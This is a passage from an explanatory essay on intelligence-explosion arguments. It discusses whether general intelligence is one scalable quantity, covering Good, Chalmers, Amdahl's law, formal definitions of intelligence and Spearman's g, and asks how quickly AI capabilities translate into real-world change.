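# Is general intelligence a single scalable quantity, and how fast do AI capabilities turn into real-world effects?

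## The argument for very rapid AI progress, and its two disputed assumptions

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, at an increasing pace. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, "however clever", at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that human intelligence would be "left far behind" and that people would never need to invent anything else.

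For decades this was a thought experiment, but it is now less hypothetical. AI developers use AI to help write the code of new AI systems and to run experiments on them, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Forecasts that AI will soon transform the world usually rely on some form of Good's argument.

### The argument in steps

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual work.
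2. Designing intelligent machines is intellectual work.
3. So the machine can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, and more intelligent than itself.
4. Its successor is in the same position, only further ahead, so the step repeats.
5. After enough repetitions, machine intelligence lies far beyond human intelligence.
6. Soon afterwards, the world outside the laboratory changes beyond recognition.

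Good's famous paragraph stops at step 5, but elsewhere he expected the explosion to "transform society in an unimaginable way" (reproduced in the quotation archive organism.earth).

Steps 3 and 4 describe recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Ord applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out, so a company could truthfully report recursive self-improvement even if no intelligence explosion is under way. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, cautions that measured gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

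What would it take for the chain to keep going? The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the most careful answer. Imagine a series of systems, each of which builds the next. The series continues only if a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers named this the proportionality thesis and considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Some arithmetic makes the stakes plain. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, halving each time, then the total never gets past about 21%, however long the series goes on. Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but still found proportionality plausible.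 (Chalmers also used a loose clock. "Soon after" meant "within decades", which is far slower than many current forecasts.)

### Two assumptions that can fail separately

The steps above lean on two claims that people often accept or reject as a package.

The single-quantity assumption is that machine intelligence is one quantity that developers can raise, and that raising it improves performance on every task, including AI research. Without something like this assumption, "more intelligent" in steps 3 to 5 has no clear meaning. The fast-effects assumption is that raising that quantity quickly changes the world outside the laboratory. Only this assumption connects step 5 to step 6. Chalmers more or less took it for granted, writing that systems with superintelligent outputs "will have a transformative impact on the rest of the world".

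Chalmers anticipated objections to treating intelligence as a single quantity, and offered a version of the argument that doesn't rely on it. This version starts with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since better programmers can build still better programmers. If large enough gains in programming always bring some gain in another ability that people care about, such as doing science, then an explosion in programming ability will raise scientific ability too. The logic holds without a single quantity, but the conclusion now depends on how far abilities rise together, which Chalmers called a substantive open question.

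The usual economic model of research also assumes a single quantity, though less visibly, because it adds up all research labour into one stock. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and replaces the single stock with two quantities, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the research output it yields per unit of computing power. Ord makes the related complaint that recent models often track the cost of AI research labour at a given level of skill, so they describe an explosion in the amount of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

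If the single-quantity assumption is false, AI systems might have many loosely related abilities, with programming the only one that speeds up its own improvement. If software firms also installed each new version the week it came out, the effects on software would arrive very quickly, but the same systems would get no better at running a hospital or choosing a research direction.

Even if intelligence is a single quantity, high capability can be slow to produce real-world effects. A highly intelligent system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use this example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they treat the delay as something to work on, for instance by asking whether simulation could replace part of the testing.

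The two assumptions overlap in AI research, because an AI laboratory is also a workplace. Its researchers have to handle ambiguous goals, and they may need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Such delays slow the self-improvement loop as well as its effects on everyone else.

### From a method to a changed organisation

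Some of the disagreement about speed comes from loosely defined terms. Capability is what an AI system can do in a test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, defines it more strictly, as only what a model does reliably under specified conditions. Deployment is putting a system to regular use in real work or daily life. Some writers also use the word for just releasing a product, which can happen in an afternoon and may have no effect.

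Between a new capability and a changed economy lie four events, which news reports tend to run together. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides that shares its title with an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives each one an example, a brake and a way of measuring it. In plainer words:

| Event | Example | What slows it | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
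| Someone finds a method | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same approaches | Benchmark scores |
| Someone builds a product on it | An AI code editor | A system that can do a task may not do it dependably | Trials of how much the product helps its users |
| People start using it | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Learning takes time | Surveys |
| Organisations change to exploit it | Developers write separate software for each client | Company structures, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

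The example in the last row concerns a shift to custom software. At present, a software company writes one large program and sells it to thousands of firms, which adapt their working habits to it. If AI made programming cheap enough, developers could work with each client, or even each team, to generate software that suits them. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan predicted that this kind of change would take decades and that its pace would depend little on how fast AI capabilities improve.

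Narayanan gave O'Reilly a 2025 figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for the gap between having a capability and using it. About a year after OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, reports that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 release began choosing the model automatically. Most users had apparently been held up by having to choose the model from a menu. A delay in the third row of the table can therefore turn out to be a fault in the second. A company can fix that sort of fault overnight, but rewriting a law or reorganising an industry takes longer.

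### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process. The standard way to calculate its effect comes from computer engineering. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Gene Amdahl (1967) argued for making single processors faster instead of connecting many together, because part of a program's work has to run in sequence no matter how many processors are available.

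The formula now called Amdahl's law takes one line to derive. Let a job last one unit of time, and let a share p of it become s times faster. That share now takes p/s. The rest still takes 1 − p. The job as a whole therefore becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

If writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, so it runs 1.37 times faster. If AI wrote the code instantly, s would be unlimited, p/s would vanish, and the project would run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times faster. The tenfold speedup already provides nearly all of that benefit, because the work that AI doesn't speed up then makes up 96% of the remaining time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in hardware design, gives a similar example in which generating candidate designs takes a fifth of the total time. Making that stage 20 times faster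 speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235.

The formula holds p fixed, but its implications for AI depend heavily on whether p stays constant. The maximum speedup is tenfold at p = 0.9 and a hundredfold at p = 0.99, and there is no limit at p = 1. Someone who expects AI to take over the last few per cent of research, including judgement and coordination, can therefore accept Amdahl's law and still forecast explosive progress.

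Real workflows also differ from the formula because they are not serial, as *Between Spark and Silicon* itself notes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to human work with AI agents, raises a well-known counterpoint from computing called Gustafson's law. When one stage of a job becomes faster, people may do much more of it in the same time instead of finishing the old job sooner. A laboratory might try fifty ideas where it once tried five. How much that helps depends on whether trying more ideas can make up for whatever is still scarce, such as good judgment about which experiments to run.

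### The main camps

Those who forecast an explosion accept both assumptions, at least roughly. Eliezer Yudkowsky restates Good's argument in terms of reinvestment, where using intelligence to improve intelligence yields growing returns. The best-known scenario in this camp is *AI 2027*. According to the essay *Lab vs. Life*, it is the most detailed public model of a rapid AI transformation.

Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this view with many of its chief executives. Both groups expect superintelligence to quickly overcome the obstacles in society. The critics conclude that slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe.

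People who build formal models often take a more conditional position. Ord and Tadepalli think an explosion is possible, and that whether it happens depends on quantities such as how long each round of improvement takes and the returns to further research.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the technology, although they concede in a footnote to their later guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

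Other critics dispute the self-improvement loop itself. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, has argued that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns prevent runaway self-improvement.

Others want to protect existing professions, procedures and rules, and to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with this camp but say it is good at spotting the bottlenecks that reduce AI's impact.

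AI researchers are divided among these positions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. The interviewers had invited 182 people, many because they had published on the subject or an earlier participant had suggested them, so the proportions describe only the 25 interviewed. In a separate pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasting experts estimated that if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, there would be an 18% chance of AI soon compressing six years of progress into two.

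### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Assessing the single-quantity assumption starts with defining what would count as a single quantity. Tests of people show whether human abilities rise and fall together, but as Chalmers pointed out, a correlation among humans need not hold among artificial systems. Statistical analyses of AI benchmark scores can test directly whether machine abilities are correlated, but only on tasks that have benchmarks. Controlled evaluations can also compare tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass tests, with open-ended ones, such as choosing a research direction. This comparison matters because AI research involves plenty of both.

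Mathematical models show what follows if the loop runs in a certain way, and which unknown number is most worth measuring. In Tadepalli's model, for example, the rate at which AI gets more efficient accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion. The numbers themselves must come from outside the models. AI companies can measure some of them internally, including rough values for p and s, although they have an interest in the results.

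For the fast-effects assumption, economic history shows how long past inventions took to have effects, but there are few cases, and AI may not resemble them. Workplace experiments can isolate an AI tool's effect on a particular task, but they usually cover a short period and test a model that is out of date by publication. Case records from individual fields show which obstacle caused a delay and whether anyone removed it. Surveys measure how many people use AI but show little about what they gain from it. National statistics cover the whole economy, but they are published late and don't separate AI's effects from those of everything else happening at the same time.

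## Definitions of intelligence, and the arguments over whether it is one thing

People often picture intelligence as a line, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and future machines beyond them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's account of "narrow AI", a program that does one job better than any person still ranks below people because it can do so little else. A system's position on the line therefore depends on both how well it does each task and how many tasks it can do, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

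### Success in every computable environment

The most ambitious definition avoids any reference to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a collection of experts' definitions into one phrase, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with a new observation and a reward. The agent's score is

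Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. One of the paper's examples is an environment that tosses two coins each round and rewards a correct guess at the number of heads. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, while always guessing none or two is right only a quarter of the time.
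- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

The weights give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations, as IQ tests do. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but no examiner would accept that answer.

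IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because it earns a high reward in chess, an environment with a small weight, and very little reward in any other.

So this definition does put every agent on one scale, but only in a weak sense. Υ is a weighted sum, and anyone can compute a weighted sum of abilities that have nothing to do with each other. Two agents could get the same score by succeeding in almost entirely different environments. A rise in Υ guarantees that an agent got better at something, but that something need not be AI research. (Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that this makes a practical test hard to build.)

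### The reference-machine problem

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, which the theory represents as a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs. The choice of machine hardly matters for measuring complexity, because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them.

For measuring intelligence it matters a great deal, because K is in the exponent. Ten additional bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how far this can go. (This is the same Hutter, criticising a measure he helped to invent.)

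Consider an environment where one particular first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all other environments a combined weight of 0.001. An agent that happens to make the fatal move then scores less than 0.001, no matter how well it does in the other environments, while an agent that makes a different move scores more than 0.999, even if it does nothing useful again.

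Leike and Hutter applied this construction to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. On a badly chosen machine, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to one. Conversely, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores almost at the top on some reference machine. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that punishes any action the agent would not have taken.

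Rigged machines can't simply be banned in favour of a natural one, because nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine leaves a similar problem, because someone must choose the trusted machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". That may be too pessimistic for practical purposes, since the proof shows that extreme reversals exist, but not that sensible machines would disagree much about ordinary agents. It does show that mathematics alone can't supply the ranking, so someone still has to judge which environments matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects simplicity as a reason for the weights.

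### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem seems to make general intelligence impossible, whatever weights one gives to different problems. It implies that any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems when each problem counts the same.

For example, suppose an algorithm sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary string and must predict the fourth. There are sixteen such strings, and every three-digit beginning continues with 0 in one string and with 1 in another. So any rule the algorithm follows, whether it spots patterns or ignores them, gets eight strings right and eight wrong.

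The theorem is correct, but its result depends almost entirely on counting each problem the same. Fewer than one in a thousand long binary strings can be compressed by more than ten bits, so almost all the problems in a uniform average are noise, with no pattern to find. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit this structure. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their own measure, because it gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

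Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one. Wherever two agents behave differently, it is possible to construct an environment that rewards the weaker agent's choice. "Better at everything" therefore can't mean better in every conceivable environment, but it could mean better at everything on a list of tasks that people care about. If one system beats another on every task, it comes out ahead under any positive weighting of the tasks. The weights matter when each system wins some of the tasks.

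Shared structure makes broad ability possible, but we can infer little about how broad it will be from the theorem's failure as an objection. Even if physics and poetry are both full of patterns, a system could learn one far more easily than the other.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet accepts that intelligence always relates to some limited range of tasks, and makes that range part of the definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a chosen scope of tasks. Roughly, each task contributes

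value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure averages these contributions over the scope. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is how far the behaviour needed in the test departs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked perfectly in training. Priors are the part of the solution already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning.

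Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, counted as 1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.8, and both start with priors of 0.2. The faster learner needs 0.2 units of experience and scores 0.8/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2, while the slower one needs 0.6 and scores 0.8/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1. The faster learner is therefore twice as intelligent on this measure, even though both play equally well.

Developers can often make a system more capable at a task by training it on far more examples. This may not make it more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because his measure divides by experience. Rising benchmark scores could therefore reflect more intelligence, more training data or both.

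Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a statistical analysis would find a general factor of fitness. That factor doesn't imply that a very fit person could cope with the surface of Venus. Chollet argues that human thinking is similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. So even if people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, the underlying ability may not extend to every task.

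Chollet sees no reason in principle why machines couldn't learn more efficiently than humans, and allows that they might also have a broader scope. He objects to an absolute scale of intelligence, of the kind Legg and Hutter wanted, but doesn't present his alternative as the one true definition.

Applying Chollet's definition still requires choosing what to measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark that builds on his idea, puts AI systems into unfamiliar game-like environments and compares the number of moves they need to solve each one with the number humans need. The paper acknowledges that collapsing data, time, computing power and risk into this one number is an "opinionated decision". Because only moves count, a system could think for an hour before each one and still score well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may measure aptitude for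 one class of puzzle. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to the definition but expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether general intelligence exists

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly over whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which only looks general. Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

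Hassabis argued that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* reports that Elon Musk made the same objection.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "general". Human abilities are narrow compared with the range of all conceivable problems but very broad compared with those of other animals or a chess program, so both men can be right. Whether the best route to powerful AI is one broad system or many specialised ones is still disputed, and calling human intelligence "general" or not doesn't settle it.

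In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), LeCun and his co-authors propose that AI should specialise. But they define the goal as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. Such a system would have many specialised skills and one very general ability to acquire them. It would give people who forecast an intelligence explosion most of what they need from the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity.

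### A profile of human abilities, added up

Another approach uses the range of human abilities as its standard. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at or above human level across that range, but people disagree about the details. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test data.

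The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percentage points of the total score, divided among narrower skills. In auditory processing, for example, speech recognition is worth four points and the quality of the system's own voice is worth three. OpenAI's GPT-5 got four and two for these and zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart, so it scored 6 out of 10 for auditory processing.

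| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

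Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-5, but comparing the two is still useful because the result depends on how their ability scores are combined. Adding the ten scores lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another, and the total more than doubled in two years. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine, whose horsepower depends on its weakest part. Taken literally, that would make the overall score the lowest of the ten. Both models would then score zero, because neither could store new long-term memories, and AI would have made no progress. Multiplying the ten scores would also give both models zero.

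In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) makes this argument against equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede the point. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

An older objection to giving machines human tests is that a computer, unlike a person as far as anyone knows, might be a bundle of separate programs written for IQ questions. Legg and Hutter pointed out that such a computer could get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of fixed question sets, and by advising testers to rephrase questions. They also describe how a strength can disguise a weakness. For instance,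 developers let a model keep very long documents in working memory, which partly hides its inability to form lasting memories.

The scale also stops at 100%, so it can measure how close a system is to an educated adult but not how far it surpasses one. Good's argument requires a measure for systems far beyond that level.

### Intelligence as power over the world

Many people use Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many environments, without the mathematics behind it. In the mathematical version, every agent faces the same simulated environments from the same starting point, but in real life people start from very different positions. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls offering a similar definition in conversation and being told that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world,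 followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The essay's subtitle gives Stalin as the most intelligent person. These leaders may well be clever, but they also have, or had, armies and civil services to help them achieve their goals.

Defining intelligence as simply the power to achieve goals in the world causes a problem for forecasting, because a superintelligent system can then transform the world by definition. The assumption that AI will have fast effects is a claim about laboratories, laws, factories and people, and it needs its own evidence, but this definition makes it look like a fact about intelligence.

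Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this distinction when they call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They propose splitting intelligence into capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's environment. They blame the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence for muddled thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

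Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is human history. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation give them vastly more control over their surroundings. So one can't infer an agent's power from its intelligence alone, and a chart that ranks mice, humans and machines by intelligence is misleading if readers take a higher rank to mean more control over the world. People and institutions can also increase or limit an AI system's power at any level of capability by deciding what it may access and who must approve its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing share of human work.

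### Replies to the charge of incoherence

Superintelligence is usually defined by cognitive performance, without reference to power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues summarise it, is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the forecasters' view in similar terms and lists the rapid transformation of the world as a separate claim. The idea of a system that outperforms people on nearly every item of a long list is coherent and, as the argument about weights showed, doesn't require a single scale. The charge of incoherence applies only to definitions that include power.

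A second reply to the historical argument is that people invented their tools and organisations, while other apes with similar hands did not. If AI systems can invent tools and coordinate with each other, then the sources of human power are open to them too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will cover the full range of human ability, including managing other AIs, and I. J. Good would have agreed. But the ability to invent a tool isn't enough to produce it, because building the factory also takes materials, permission and time. People needed thousands of years to accumulate their tools and institutions. AI might need far less, but we can't work out how much less from the definition of capability.

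People might also hand over power voluntarily. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagined company heads relying on AI for most or all of their big decisions, and asks what is normal about that. A chief executive who always follows the AI's advice keeps formal authority but loses much of the actual control. Separating capability from power makes this transfer visible, but doesn't guarantee that people will refuse it.

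The distinction between capability and power matters least inside an AI laboratory. A system that does AI research needs computing power and permission to run experiments, and its developer has strong reasons to provide both. It doesn't need political power or control of factories. The distinction is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that superintelligence would transform the world than to the claim that AI could recursively improve itself. Narayanan seems to accept something close to this. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he again makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

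### What arguments from definition can settle

Definitions can rule out some claims about intelligence. No agent is better than all others in every conceivable environment, any single score for a mixed profile of abilities depends on how someone chose to weight them, and a high test score is not the same as power over the world. Forecasters who assume otherwise on any of these points need to change their argument.

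An AI system could start a loop of self-improvement even if its abilities were very uneven. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion needs only an ability that improves itself and raises other abilities along with it. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from recursive AI, which could carry out all of AI research without human help, and they note that strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before or after AGI.

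Suppose a developer doubles a model's skill at programming. If intelligence is defined as a sum of performance with suitable weights, the model now counts as more intelligent, but we can't tell from the definition whether its other abilities will also improve, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. Only measurements can show that, and the longest record of such measurements comes from tests of people.

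## What tests of people show about a general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, a study of whether children who do well at one kind of mental work also do well at others. At a school that prepared boys for Harrow, he ranked the pupils in four school subjects (after allowing for their ages), in music, and in how well they could hear which of two notes was higher. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

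| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation in the table is positive, even the one between classics and music. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that anything else an activity requires is specific to that activity.

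The sample was small for such a broad conclusion. Only 33 boys completed the listening test, and Spearman based some of the correlations on the 22 who took music lessons. His correction for measurement error also gave a correlation of 1.01 in one case, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. But later researchers found the same pattern with many other tests and populations, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. According to *g versus c* (2021), though, tables of correlations between the items in IQ tests often include some that are close to zero or negative.

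### How factor analysis turns correlations into g

Factor analysis is a family of methods that asks how few underlying dimensions can reproduce the correlations among many scores. The simplest version has one dimension, the general factor or g, and treats each person's score on a test as

score = loading × g + specific part.

The loading is how strongly the test depends on g. The specific part covers everything that affects this test alone, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other, and all scores are on the same standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

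Suppose a single factor explains the correlations between four tests, with loadings a, b, c and d. The tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give abcd each time. For the boys' four school subjects in Spearman's data, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, so a single factor fits fairly well.

Now take four tests where every pair correlates at 0.5. A loading of about 0.71 on each test reproduces the whole table, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Researchers often use a close relative of factor analysis, principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the variation by using bigger weights.) Here the best weights are equal, at 0.5 each. If each test has a variance of 1, the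 variance of the total is

0.25 × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5.

The 12 comes from counting each of the six pairs of tests twice. The 2.5 is the eigenvalue of the first component. The four tests have a combined variance of 4, so the first component accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of it. The other three components account for 12.5% each.

In real test batteries, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). Such percentages are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the number of tests. If all the tests correlate at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance with four tests but 52.5% with twenty. Even four unrelated tests would give a first component of 25%. The component also absorbs some of what is specific to each test. In the example with four correlated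 tests, g itself explains only 50% of the variance, which is the square of its loading on each test.

### A thermometer or an economic index

A factor can be a cause of the scores or just a summary of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If someone puts several cheap thermometers in different places, factor analysis of the readings will recover the temperature, which causes them. An economic index also summarises many related numbers, but it doesn't make companies succeed or fail.

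Physical fitness, which Chollet compared with intelligence, seems closer to an index. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the blogger dynomight (2021) looked at fitness tests of several hundred Michigan students, from hand grip to pull-ups, and found that most pairs of tests correlated positively and none negatively. One number can therefore describe a student's fitness reasonably well, but that doesn't mean the number causes the results.

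Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy, so he favoured the causal reading. Others have proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size. Jensen (1984), in *General Intelligence Factor*, called g the largest single source of differences in complex mental work, but conceded that no theory of what it is was generally accepted. More than thirty years later, van der Maas and colleagues reported that there was still no consensus.

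### Thomson's random elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a table like Spearman's can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 independent elements, which might be skills, habits or pieces of knowledge. People who are good at one element are no more likely to be good at another. Each test uses a random half of the elements, so two tests use 500 each and share about 250. If all elements matter equally, the correlation between the two scores is 250/500 = 0.5.

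More generally, if two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, they share a fraction p₁p₂, and the expected correlation is

p₁p₂ / (√p₁ × √p₂) = √(p₁p₂).

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, this is again 0.5. Four such tests produce the same table as before and the same first component of 62.5%, although the model contains no single general ability. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) conclude in *Measuring mental capacity* that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable.

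Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson merely restated g. Tredoux argues that the elements have to help on whatever tests use them, so the pool of elements is general intelligence divided into small parts. This is fair as a description of who scores well, but the models differ on what happens when someone improves. Raising a single general ability would raise all four scores, while improving one of Thomson's elements would raise only two of them on average.

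Thomson's model has other problems. Conway and colleagues complain that he never said what the elements were. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued that if tests draw on random samples of the mind, then brain damage should impair thinking in general, but it sometimes destroys only one specific ability. They also pointed to some very narrow tests that have high loadings on g. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

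### Abilities that help each other grow

Another explanation, called mutualism, starts with how abilities develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed the mathematics from models of species in an ecosystem. Ability i grows at the rate

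dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ.

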